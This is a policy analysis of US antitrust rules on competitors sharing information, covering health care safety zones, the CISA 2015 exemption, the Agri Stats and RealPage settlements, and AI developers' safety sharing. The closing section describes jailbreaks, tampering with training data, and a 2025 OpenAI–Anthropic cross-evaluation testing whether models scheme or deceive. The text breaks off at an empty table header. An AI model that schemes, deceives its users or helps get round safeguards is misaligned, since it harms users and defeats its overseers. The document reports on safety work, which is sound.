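- A venture that wins an antitrust damages suit may be able to recover its attorney's fees, generally if the plaintiff's claim was frivolous or in bad faith.
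- A venture that notifies both agencies can limit a successful plaintiff to actual damages, with interest and costs, instead of three times the loss.

The first two protections are automatic, but members get the limit on damages only if they notify the agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The government then publishes their names and the venture's general objectives. The limit covers only conduct within the scope of the notification, so members cannot register a research project and then claim the lower damages for something else they did together.

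The Act's definition of a joint venture includes collecting, exchanging and analyzing research information. It excludes exchanges about costs, sales, prices or marketing unless the venture reasonably needs them. For companies that only want to share research, the Act is in some ways more valuable than Statement 6 was, because it binds private plaintiffs and has no limit on market share. Even so, relatively few collaborations had used its protections by the time the agencies were drafting the 2000 Guidelines.

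### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

Companies attacked by hackers often want to warn their competitors, who may be the next target. On April 10, 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department issued a joint statement to reassure them that "properly designed cyber threat information sharing is not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (quoted in Braverman, 2014, *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*). William Baer, who then ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called the question an "antitrust no-brainer", according to the National Law Review's *DOJ and FTC Opine on Information Sharing* (2014).

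The agencies' main reason was that they considered threat data highly technical and very different from current or future prices or output, as Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* explains. The address of a malicious server, for instance, does not help a bank predict what interest rate its rival will offer. The agencies also thought sharing could make networks safer and reduce costs. They expected companies to have safeguards that kept competitively sensitive information out of the exchange.

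The Justice Department had already taken a similar position in 2000 in a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific proposed arrangement. The 2014 statement explained how the agencies would analyze an exchange, but it had no numerical conditions like those in Statement 6. As Braverman notes, it also did not reduce a company's liability under privacy laws.

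### The 2015 Act and its expiry dates

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which contains an antitrust exemption. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, private companies do not violate "any provision of antitrust laws" by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or by helping one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The exemption applies only when the purpose is to protect an information system or the information on it.

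An indicator might be a malicious website, the activity of a known attacker or a new technique. Before sharing one, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use a technical tool that does so. If the company follows the rules, courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over the sharing, including suits unrelated to antitrust.

Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolizing or boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". The Act therefore protects a technical warning but not business plans that a company passes along with it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) adds that the Act does not specifically address artificial intelligence.

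The weakness of this protection is that it keeps expiring. Congress originally set it to end on September 30, 2025, and let it lapse on that date. A spending law revived it in November 2025 through January 30, 2026, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Congress began work on another extension shortly before that deadline, but President Trump did not sign it until February 3, four days late. That law moved the end date to September 30, 2026, and applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap funding measure later moved the date to December 11, 2026.

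Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to renew the Act for ten years. They argued that advanced AI systems have shortened the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the annual defense bill included a ten-year extension, but the Senate version did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, would support a long renewal only if it came with limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, whose past work he considers a threat to free speech. On December 8, House lawmakers introduced another stopgap bill to extend the Act (Matishak 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*).

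Anything a company shared before an expiry date stays protected afterwards. But during a lapse, it has to decide whether to share without knowing if Congress will restore the exemption retroactively. The 2014 statement still gives it some reassurance about the agencies, but against private plaintiffs it has only the ordinary defense that the exchange was reasonable.

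## The withdrawal of 2023 and the reasons given for it

Unlike the cyber threat law, the health care statements had no expiry date. They remained agency policy until 2023, when the Justice Department and then the FTC withdrew them as outdated. Doha Mekki, the second-ranking official in the department's Antitrust Division, gave the fullest explanation. She argued that meeting several of the conditions in Statement 6 no longer made an exchange safe.

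### How the agencies withdrew the statements

In the White House's *Executive Order 14036* (2021), signed on July 9, President Biden made it federal policy to use the antitrust laws against excessive concentration, especially in labor, farm, health care and technology markets. He also encouraged the attorney general and the FTC's chair to consider revising the 2016 guidance for human resources staff. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) gave as the reason that the guidance let third parties supply wage data to employers but not to workers, and that employers might use the data to hold down pay.

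Lina Khan already chaired the FTC, and Jonathan Kanter took charge of the Antitrust Division that November. Commentators usually describe both as neo-Brandeisian. The Source on Healthcare Price and Competition's *DOJ Withdraws Decades Old Guidance on Antitrust Enforcement in Health Care* calls the department's withdrawal "a direct response" to the order. That is plausible, although Mekki did not mention the order in her speech, and the order asked for a review of a different document, the 2016 guidance. That guidance did, however, refer employers to Statement 6 for details.

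Mekki announced the withdrawal on February 2, 2023, at a conference of antitrust lawyers in Miami. The next day the Justice Department withdrew the 1993 and 1996 health care statements and the 2011 statement on accountable care organizations. In its release, the department called them "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing", and Kanter said the step was long overdue.

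The FTC withdrew the 1996 and 2011 statements five months after the DOJ acted, in a 3–0 vote on July 14. Its copies were still on its website on February 6, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' client memo *DOJ Antitrust Division Withdraws Three Health Care Policy Statements* (2023). Until July, a hospital whose pay survey met every condition had a promise from the FTC but not from the DOJ.

Mekki spoke mostly about information exchange, but the agencies withdrew whole documents, including the parts on mergers and shared equipment. One safety zone had covered mergers in which one hospital had fewer than 100 beds and fewer than 40 inpatients on an average day. More than 3,400 American hospitals, over 56% of the total, had fewer than 100 beds in 2022, according to *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*, a critique by the American Action Forum, a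 think tank. The agencies also withdrew the statement that had reassured hospitals like the three in Maine that wanted to share a scanner.

### Intermediaries

Statement 6 required a third party to manage the survey. Mekki argued that an exchange through an intermediary can do as much harm as a direct one, and sometimes more. In a note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Information Exchanges Between Competitors Under Competition Law* (2010), the US government had instead described direct exchanges as more likely to be anticompetitive. Both claims can be true, because an intermediary makes coordination harder if it hides individual companies' figures, but easier if it checks the figures and puts them in a common format.

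The best evidence for Mekki's view is a complaint that the Justice Department (2022) filed against three poultry processors, a consulting firm called WMS and its president, Jonathan Meng. The defendants settled, so no court tested the allegations. According to the department, many processors had swapped pay data directly before 2000, when they hired WMS to give the exchange "a veneer of legitimacy". A steering committee of processors still decided what the survey covered. The companies also met every year, it said, and until 2018 they held round-table discussions of pay without Meng present.

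WMS allegedly made the exchange more useful for coordination. From 2005 its survey included future raises, and from 2006 it had a column comparing each year's actual pay changes with those forecast a year earlier. If a company had forecast a 3% raise and then paid 4%, its rivals could see the difference. The department argued that this discouraged companies from exceeding their forecasts to attract workers.

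But Statement 6 protected only surveys that met all its conditions. The processors allegedly exchanged current and future pay in a form that let them identify one another, so this survey was never inside the safety zone. The case therefore does not show that the zone as a whole protected harmful exchanges.

Wolters Kluwer's *Information Sharing* describes an earlier FTC case in which three makers of iron pipe fittings, with more than 90% of sales between them, sent monthly sales data to an accounting firm, which combined the figures and sent them back. The data were typically no more than 45 days old. The exchange did not meet the safety zone's conditions on data age and number of participants, so the FTC was able to challenge it while the zone still existed.

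### Old data and new software

Mekki saw the requirement that data be more than three months old as a relic of a time when companies shared information in manila envelopes and by fax. She compared keeping the safety zones to applying specifications for cassette tapes to digital streaming. She argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms can extract value from old data that a person reading a printed survey would miss.

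Old prices can help a company predict a rival's current prices if they reveal a rule the rival still follows. Suppose a hotel raises its rates by $10 whenever it is more than 90% full. A competitor that works this out from last year's data can predict today's rate from today's occupancy.

Software may also help companies work back from averages to individual figures. Suppose six hospitals of equal size take part in a pay survey and their average wage is $40. One hospital drops out, nobody changes their pay, and the next average is $39.60. The six wages added up to $240 and the remaining five add up to $198, so the hospital that left was paying $42. Both averages had at least five contributors, none of which supplied more than 25% of the data. This sum is easy to do by hand, but a computer can look for such cases across thousands of job titles and locations. Statement 6 did forbid results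 that allowed recipients to identify one provider's pay, so publishing both averages would have broken its last condition, but the survey's organizer might not notice.

Mekki offered little evidence for this part of her case. She cited research suggesting that pricing algorithms can soften competition, and a criminal case in which an online seller of wall posters admitted fixing prices. Both concern how companies use algorithms to set prices, and she cited nothing to show that averages more than three months old had helped competitors coordinate. She also limited the claim to "some products or services". The claim is most convincing for businesses such as hotels and airlines, which change prices constantly and collect a great deal of data, and much less so for a yearly survey of nurses' pay.

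### Five participants and the cases Mekki cited

Mekki also argued that an exchange with five or more participants can still be harmful, especially if together they have a large share of the market. This is her strongest point, because Statement 6 set no limit on combined market share. If five hospitals each employed a fifth of a city's nurses, a survey of all five could qualify even though it covered the whole local market. By contrast, the general safety zone in the 2000 Guidelines for collaborations applied only up to a combined share of 20%.

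Mekki gave examples from the department's work. At least 15 poultry processors had allegedly taken part in the pay exchange at some point, and the department put the conspirators' combined share of poultry plant jobs at more than 90%. In 2018 the department also sued over more than twelve television station groups exchanging information about advertising. She quoted Sotomayor's remark in *Todd* that a very small group of companies may have less need for an elaborate data exchange than a larger group.

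Mekki cited the Supreme Court's decisions in *Container* and *American Column*. The second is a little odd as a choice for one of Kanter's deputies, since Brandeis dissented from it. She mentioned neither his dissent nor *Maple Flooring*, in which the Court approved an exchange four years later. The government's 2010 note had discussed both *American Column* and *Maple Flooring*, and had quoted the latter on the benefits of spreading commercial knowledge.

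Mekki was legally entitled to cite the majority opinion, and she used the case only to show that courts have condemned exchanges among many companies. But the case is weak evidence against Statement 6, because the hardwood producers disclosed individual companies' prices, as did the box makers in *Container*. Neither exchange would have come close to qualifying for the safety zone. Mekki said that worrying conduct can satisfy "many if not all" of the safety zones' conditions, but she did not identify an exchange that had satisfied all of them and still harmed competition.

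### Use outside health care

Mekki said that companies had misread the safety zones and applied them to industries the agencies never intended them to cover. The Federal Trade Commission repeated this when it explained its reasons more fully, and added that employers had used the zones to share sensitive wage and benefit information. The Commission's only source was Mekki's speech, which gave no example of an industry that had misapplied the guidance.

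This reason is hard to square with the agencies' own record, because they had encouraged other industries to use the same conditions for years:

- In 2007 the Justice Department said it would not oppose a survey of small and medium-sized trucking companies. Third parties would run it, the data would be at least three months old, and the organizers would publish results only if five or more companies replied.
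- In December 2014 the FTC published advice for competitors in general on its blog. It listed the conditions of Statement 6 and wrote that the agencies would generally not challenge a data exchange that met them. It did not mention that the zone applied only to health care.
- In the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Guidance for Human Resource Professionals* (2016), the agencies twice referred readers to Statement 6, once in answer to a question about an industry-wide wage survey.

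An employer that followed this advice could fairly say it had used the safety zone as the agencies suggested. The agencies were free to change their minds, but they were partly responsible for the zone's spread to other industries.

The stronger complaint is that some companies appeared to meet the safety zone's conditions without actually meeting them. Meng said in a sworn declaration that the poultry processors wanted "the appearance of compliance with the Safe Harbor guidelines". In 2012 the steering committee decided to distribute hourly pay data that would let members identify one another. When Meng objected that this would not comply with the agencies' guidance, the committee asked him not to raise the problem with the other companies.

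The agencies could treat this episode as a reason to withdraw the guidance, since it had given a bad exchange some legal cover, but the episode also shows that the guidance did some good. Meng could tell that the plan went beyond what the guidance allowed because Statement 6 set out the conditions, and the department later used his warnings in its complaint. Without published conditions, a consultant in his position would have a harder time persuading clients that they had gone too far.

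### The objections and the agencies' reply

Both agencies also argued that health care had changed. Mekki pointed out that large insurers now own medical providers, data companies and clinics, which may alter how they compete. The FTC wrote more generally of "profound changes" over thirty years. Hogan Lovells' *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies* objected that the FTC had not explained what was outdated about the statements. That objection seems right, though Mekki had at least tried to explain.

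Melinda Hatton, general counsel of the American Hospital Association, called the claim that the statements were too permissive an "unsupported assertion" in the association's *DOJ withdraws certain health care antitrust enforcement guidance* (2023). She also described withdrawing them all without consultation as "unnecessary and reckless". The association had asked for new guidelines for years, but it wanted hospitals to have more flexibility, while the agencies wanted them to have less.

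The agencies could have tightened the conditions instead of abandoning them, for example by adding a limit on combined market share or requiring older data where companies use software to set prices. Mekki did not explain why they chose not to, and said only that the department had no immediate plans to replace the statements. One possible reason is that any fixed threshold encourages companies to design an exchange that just meets it.

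The lack of a replacement bothered lawyers in other industries too. Winston & Strawn's *No More Antitrust “Safety Zones” (Part II)* (2023) noted that the conditions had strongly influenced how trade associations and data companies collect and report industry figures. The firm complained that businesses would now have to infer the rules from enforcement actions that depend on particular facts. It saw the withdrawal as part of a pattern, and there was some basis for this. Six days after withdrawing the health care statements, the FTC voted to discourage reliance on 11 of its older letters and reports about pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription drug plans for insurers, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Additional Withdrawals of Long-Standing Guidance and Newly Proposed Merger Guidelines*. The agencies proposed new merger guidelines that same week but offered no new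 guidance on information exchange.

The agencies replied that companies already had guidance. The Justice Department pointed to its recent enforcement actions and its public advocacy for competition. The FTC pointed to its own cases and policy statements and said it would apply the general principles of antitrust law, as it does in every market. The American Action Forum answered that the withdrawn statements had guided those earlier cases, so the cases could not replace the statements.

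More basically, enforcement actions offer limited guidance because agencies sue over conduct they think is illegal. A lawyer can learn from the poultry complaint that rivals should not exchange next year's raises, but not whether eight employers may share six-month-old averages. Advisory opinions are more useful for that kind of question. In 2010, for example, FTC staff told Rx-360, a consortium of drug and biotechnology companies, that they did not intend to recommend a challenge to its plan to share quality and safety audits of common suppliers. The plan did not require members to exchange competitively significant information and had protections against misuse. The 2023 withdrawals left such opinions in place, and companies could still ask for new ones. But each opinion deals with one proposal, and a company has to describe its plans to the government and wait for an answer.

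Critics also feared that companies would give up harmless benchmarking, in which they compare their prices or pay with an industry average. The Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission had recognized in Statement 6 that such surveys can help a hospital offer pay that attracts good staff. The American Action Forum predicted fewer new exchanges, but it wrote before the FTC acted and had no figures showing that anyone had stopped exchanging information. The agencies gave no estimate of the harm done by surveys that met all the conditions, so neither side showed whether the safety zone had done more good than harm.

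### What changed and what did not

From July 14, providers whose survey met every condition of Statement 6 no longer had either agency's promise not to sue. The withdrawal also had some effects outside health care, because the agencies had referred to the safety zones in the 2016 employment guidance and a March 2020 statement on COVID-19. Paul, Weiss advised clients that those documents no longer reflected the Justice Department's intentions on information exchange.

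Mekki also warned that the department would look harder at mergers in industries with a history of coordination, especially if the merging companies had taken part in an anticompetitive exchange. A company that shared information with rivals therefore had to consider how the department might view the exchange if the company tried to buy one of them years later.

Section 1 and the decisions interpreting it stayed the same, so a survey that was lawful in January 2023 was still lawful in August, and private plaintiffs could sue as before. Mekki suggested rethinking whether the two *Gypsum* factors, market structure and the nature of the information, are enough to detect modern harms. The department can choose its cases with that in mind, as it did when it sued a data company that sends weekly reports to rival meat processors, but it has to persuade a court to change the test.

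The withdrawals did not affect the 2000 Guidelines for collaborations, which lasted until December 2024, or the 2014 statement on cyber threats. President Trump revoked Biden's competition order in *Executive Order 14337* (2025), but this did not restore the health care statements, because the agencies had withdrawn them by their own decisions.

Statement 6 protected surveys of prices and pay, and Mekki's objections were about competitively sensitive information of that kind. She did not dispute the FTC's 2014 advice that highly technical information is less likely to cause concern. The withdrawal removed thresholds that an AI developer might have followed when using a consultant to compare its researchers' salaries with those at rival companies, but those thresholds had never covered engineers who call a rival about a flaw in the rival's model.

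## Enforcement after the withdrawal, 2023 to 2026

On September 28, 2023, eleven weeks after the FTC withdrew the health care statements, the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collects and redistributes data for meat processors. In August 2024 it sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. Both exchanges involved recent, detailed information, and neither would have met the conditions of Statement 6 even if the safety zone had covered meat and housing. The department could therefore have brought both cases without the withdrawal.

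### Agri Stats and the meat processors

Agri Stats took data directly from the accounting systems of competing chicken, pork and turkey processors. The data covered prices, costs, output, wages and profit margins, down to the customer and price for each sale. The processors made more than 90% of the country's sales of chicken, 80% of pork and 90% of turkey, according to *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*, a statement by the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group.

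The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains the eventual settlement, describes the reports Agri Stats sent back to processors. The weekly reports contained data 6 to 13 days old, and the monthly reports data 30 to 60 days old. Agri Stats usually named the participants, and some product categories had only two. It sorted meat so finely that a processor could compare its boneless chicken breasts with rivals' breasts of the same weight and packaging.

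Suppose a processor sells a million pounds of one product at $2.00 a pound, while the national average is $2.20 and only one of its five rivals charges less. Its sales report would show that it ranked fifth out of six on price and could make another $200,000 by charging the average. The processor would also know that a customer who objected to a price increase would have trouble finding cheaper meat. The customer could not make the same comparison, because Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to meat buyers.

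The complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), also alleges that a Smithfield executive summarized Agri Stats' consulting advice as "Just raise your price." According to the complaint, Agri Stats audited processors' figures and gave reports only to processors that supplied data for all their facilities. To persuade Tyson to include all its pork plants, Agri Stats promised to get JBS and Hormel "completely onboard", and both joined within the year. The promise and the two companies' participation are useful evidence of the agreement that Section 1 requires.

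The government's economist, Marc Rysman, tested whether processors used the reports to compete or to raise prices. In a competitive market, unusually high prices should fall about as often as unusually low prices rise. He found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats had marked as low as to cut one it had marked as high. Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits. Rysman estimated that, after allowing for other influences, pork prices then fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon, and fell by about 8.6% after it stopped.

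These effects are large, but nobody tested the estimates at trial. The pandemic disrupted meat supplies a few months after the pork and turkey reports stopped, so those two estimates probably depend a good deal on how well Rysman accounted for the disruption. Agri Stats argued that the government had no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market and compared its reports to ordinary benchmarking, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). The judge declined to rule for the company without a trial. The trial, planned for May 2026, would have been the first in decades in which federal enforcers focused on an information exchange.

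Instead, the parties filed a settlement on May 7. Agri Stats must stop distributing sales reports, replace most figures for individual facilities with averages, and offer most of its remaining reports to anyone who wants to buy them. A monitor will supervise the company for up to seven years. Agri Stats also agreed to pay $350,000 to the six states that had joined the suit, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. The settlement becomes a final judgment only if the court finds it in the public interest, but an interim order has required Agri Stats to follow the terms since May 18.

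### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage gave its customers a recommended rent rather than a report on their rivals. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar, used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The software used these data each time it ran to price floor plans and individual apartments.

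The department alleged that landlords had made two kinds of unlawful agreement with RealPage, one to share the data and one to use software that would align their prices. Some built-in rules, called "guardrails", overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings for the software's users.

A 2022 ProPublica investigation into RealPage's software prompted dozens of tenants to sue. ProPublica also reported that the government's evidence included a landlord that began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. This alone is weak evidence of harm, because it does not show how much the landlord would have raised rents without the software. Stephen Weissman, a lawyer for RealPage, said the company believed its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

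RealPage settled with the department in November 2025. When its software calculates a rent, it can now use only the landlord's own data and public information, with narrow exceptions. For example, a building with less than two years of history may sometimes borrow data from a building in a different local area. RealPage may train its models on rival landlords' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease. Its three existing models may not distinguish between areas within a state, and future models trained on confidential data may not distinguish between any areas of the country. A monitor will supervise the company for three years.

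The 12-month limit shows why the old three-month rule would have worked badly for rents. A tenant who signs a one-year lease in January is still paying the same rent in May, so the four-month-old figure is a current price. Under the settlement, RealPage cannot train a model on that lease until the following January. If the lease runs for two years, RealPage must wait until the following May, because the settlement treats lease data as inactive after 16 months. Only about 7% of leases last longer than a year.

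This supports Mekki's complaint that three months was too short, although extracting a current price from an old lease did not require machine learning. By allowing older data in training, the department also accepted that rivals' confidential figures can become old enough to use.

A federal judge approved the government's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The government had added six landlords to the case in January 2025. In July 2026, Willow Bridge became the fourth of them to settle, after Cortland, Greystar and LivCor, according to Multifamily Dive. Several states continued to press their own claims against RealPage and opposed the company's argument that the federal settlement had made those claims moot (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

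Renters recovered far more money through private lawsuits than the states did from either company. In October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A promise from the agencies would not have removed the risk of such lawsuits for a company thinking about sharing information.

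### Whether the settlements work as guidance

The department settled both cases through consent decrees, which take effect as court orders. With the safety zone gone, lawyers have looked to these decrees for the numbers that Statement 6 used to provide.

| | Statement 6 | RealPage decree | Agri Stats decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of data | More than three months | At least 12 months, and not from an active lease, for training | 45 days on average; 90 days for production decisions |
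| Detail | At least five providers per statistic, none above 25% | Models trained by state, or nationally for future models | At least three processors, none above 70%, where a statistic covers half of an industry's sales or more |
| Recent prices | Not allowed | No confidential data from rivals when setting a rent, with narrow exceptions | No sales reports |
| Monitor | None | Three years | Up to seven years |

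Oddly, the Agri Stats decree's numerical limits are looser than those of the safety zone that the department had called overly permissive. Suppose three chicken processors contribute to an average wage, one of them employs 60% of the workers, and the data are 50 days old on average. The average could satisfy the decree's numerical limits but would have failed Statement 6 on age, number of participants and largest share. The decree's main safeguard is that workers and customers can buy the report too. Statement 6 let competitors keep the results to themselves. Brandeis had defended the hardwood plan partly because outsiders could see its reports.

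Wilson Sonsini's *Agri Stats Settlement Clarifies DOJ Views on Information Sharing* (2026) treats the decree as a statement of policy. Holt, Phibbs and colleagues, in *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information*, conclude from the RealPage terms that the department will judge the age of data market by market. The difference between 12 months for rents and 45 days for chicken supports their conclusion.

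The department's explanation of the Agri Stats decree is more useful to other companies than the decree's numbers. The department says an exchange is riskier if the information is competitively sensitive, recent, or broken down by company or product; if competitors can trust it, perhaps because a third party audits it; or if only one side of the market can see it. Most of these factors resemble the questions Sotomayor asked in *Todd*, but the emphasis on reliability is newer. The department set no thresholds, and wrote that companies should view the risks from the information's age and level of detail as a "spectrum".

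The decrees have replaced some of the withdrawn guidance, but they don't promise other companies that similar exchanges will go unchallenged. They bind only the parties, and the Justice Department negotiated their terms to remedy particular conduct. In the RealPage case, it wrote that the right limits on confidential data require an "industry- and fact-specific analysis". A judge who approves a decree does not decide whether a milder exchange would be lawful, so a trade association in 2026 can only argue that its survey is less risky than Agri Stats' reports were.

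### The withdrawal of the 2000 Guidelines

On December 11, 2024, the agencies also withdrew the 2000 Guidelines on collaborations between competitors. The FTC voted 3–2 along party lines. The majority gave several reasons:

- Courts had decided important cases since 2000 that the Guidelines did not reflect, according to Stevens & Lee's *DOJ and FTC Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. Bedoya, a commissioner in the majority, listed five that the agencies had cited, three of them from the Supreme Court.
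- The Guidelines relied on older policy documents that were out of date or no longer in force. These included the 1993 health care statements, so the agencies' first withdrawal became part of the case for their second.
- The Guidelines did not deal with newer technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing, and they risked creating safe harbors with "no basis in antitrust statutes", in the agencies' words, which Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reported.

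Andrew Ferguson, whom President-elect Trump had just chosen to chair the FTC, dissented, as did the other Republican commissioner, Melissa Holyoak. According to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ and FTC Withdraw Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, they objected that the Democratic leadership had left the Guidelines alone for almost four years and then withdrawn them weeks before a change of administration. This is a fair complaint about who should have made the decision, but it does not rebut the majority's claim that the Guidelines were out of date.

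The agencies did not replace the withdrawn guidelines, which was a more practical problem. They told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions, and said the withdrawal did not change how they would examine collaborations, according to Foley & Lardner's *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. A company with experienced antitrust lawyers could probably manage with that, but smaller ones lost the document that explained the agencies' method step by step. In 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines.

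The December 2024 withdrawal probably mattered more than the 2023 one to companies that want to do research together, because the Guidelines dealt directly with research, while Statement 6 was about prices and pay. For example, the Guidelines' safety zone for research could have covered two AI developers working together on ways to detect when a model is deceiving its users, as long as three comparable rivals were still working on the problem independently. After the withdrawal, the agencies no longer offered that assurance.

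The loss of the safety zone had a limited effect because the zone had never covered a collaboration among all the leading developers. Research partners also kept the protections of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which the agencies could not withdraw.

### Enforcement after January 2025

The Trump administration continued the Agri Stats and RealPage cases it inherited. In March 2026 the Justice Department also filed a statement in a private suit against turkey producers accused of exchanging price data through Agri Stats, though it took no position on who should win, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, said in April that he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", as quoted in Semafor's *DOJ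 antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Daniel Glad, the division's head of criminal enforcement, gave a fuller account in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. He presented the RealPage settlement as a remedy aimed at one problem, the use of rivals' confidential information in place of independent decisions, and noted that it did not ban pricing software. He also said it stopped RealPage from reporting rents for areas smaller than a state, although the department, in its own explanation, describes the state-level limit as a restriction on model training.

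Glad focused mainly on when such arrangements become crimes. Suppose two competitors give confidential data to the same AI model and follow the prices it recommends. Antitrust lawyers picture the model's supplier as the hub of a wheel, its contracts with the competitors as the spokes, and any agreement between the competitors themselves as the rim. Glad said the case depends on whether there is a rim. Without one, courts apply the rule of reason. If the competitors understood that their data would help set each other's prices, and took part on that basis, the per se rule and criminal charges become possible.

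Glad pointed out that courts were already drawing this distinction. In December 2024 a judge in Seattle allowed a per se claim against Yardi, another maker of rental software, to go ahead. Judges in two cases about hotel pricing software dismissed the claims, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. Glad stressed that he was not previewing a theory for charging anyone over AI-generated prices.

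Glad also warned that a lawyer's approval is no defense to a criminal antitrust charge, though prosecutors may consider it when deciding whether to bring one. That makes official guidance more valuable to a cautious company, whose own lawyers cannot offer the same protection. But the crimes he described were fixing prices, dividing markets and rigging bids, and he was worried about companies using AI models to coordinate prices, not about AI developers warning one another of flaws.

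Neither Agri Stats nor RealPage concerned safety information, but the Justice Department's explanation of the Agri Stats settlement could still trouble AI developers. The department wrote that sharing efficient production methods can help weaker companies improve, but can also discourage innovation if rivals quickly copy the results. A plaintiff could argue that sharing a safety technique between developers discourages innovation in the same way, especially if the technique also makes a model more attractive to customers.

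The other remark came from Assefi, in the Justice Department's announcement of the settlement. He called it "a significant red flag" when companies consider information too sensitive for the broader market but share it with their closest competitors. This test is sensible for chicken prices but works badly for a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, because developers may have good reason to tell one another about it and keep it from the public until they have fixed it.

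## What rival AI developers have shared since 2023, and whether antitrust held them back

Six large AI developers already exchange confidential warnings about flaws and dangers in their models through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the forum in July 2023, according to AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023). The announcement came less than two weeks after the FTC withdrew its health care statements. Amazon and Meta joined later.

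### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's founders wanted it to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. Its members took 20 months to agree on a secure way to share such information among themselves. At first the Forum arranged only a few warnings, based on material its members were publishing. It helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and when OpenAI published reports on threats.

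In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities.** These include jailbreaks, tampering with training data, and other ways to defeat a model's safeguards.
- **Threats.** Members can tell one another who is trying to break into or manipulate their models, and how.
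- **Capabilities of concern.** A member can report that a model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or that it can act with worrying independence.

In the earlier example, the flaw the engineers wanted to phone a rival about would fall into the first category. If both companies belonged to the Forum, the engineers could report it under rules the companies' lawyers had already approved.

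Only members can take part in the agreement, and they may choose not to share a problem. The three categories do not cover prices, costs, launch dates or how a company should respond to a warning. The Forum spent about a year defining this scope with its members' technical experts and lawyers.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for "dual-use" requests, such as a question about a virus that could come from a student or from someone planning an attack. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

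This is good evidence that members share information, but it gives little indication of how much. The Forum did not count the warnings or describe a flaw that one member fixed because another reported it, and it has an obvious interest in presenting its work as a success. Some important developers are also not members, including SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and no startup is a member either, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out.

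### The 2025 cross-evaluation

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in June and early July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies published their results simultaneously on August 27.

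Every model was already on the market. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the public API (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI usually let the Claude models reason before answering, and repeated some tests with reasoning turned off. It made few changes to its tests. It warned against exact comparisons because each company knows its own models better and has different access to them.

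OpenAI tested whether models follow instructions in the right order of priority, resist jailbreaks, and avoid false statements, and whether they scheme, which roughly means pursuing a goal by deceiving people.

| Test | What the model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
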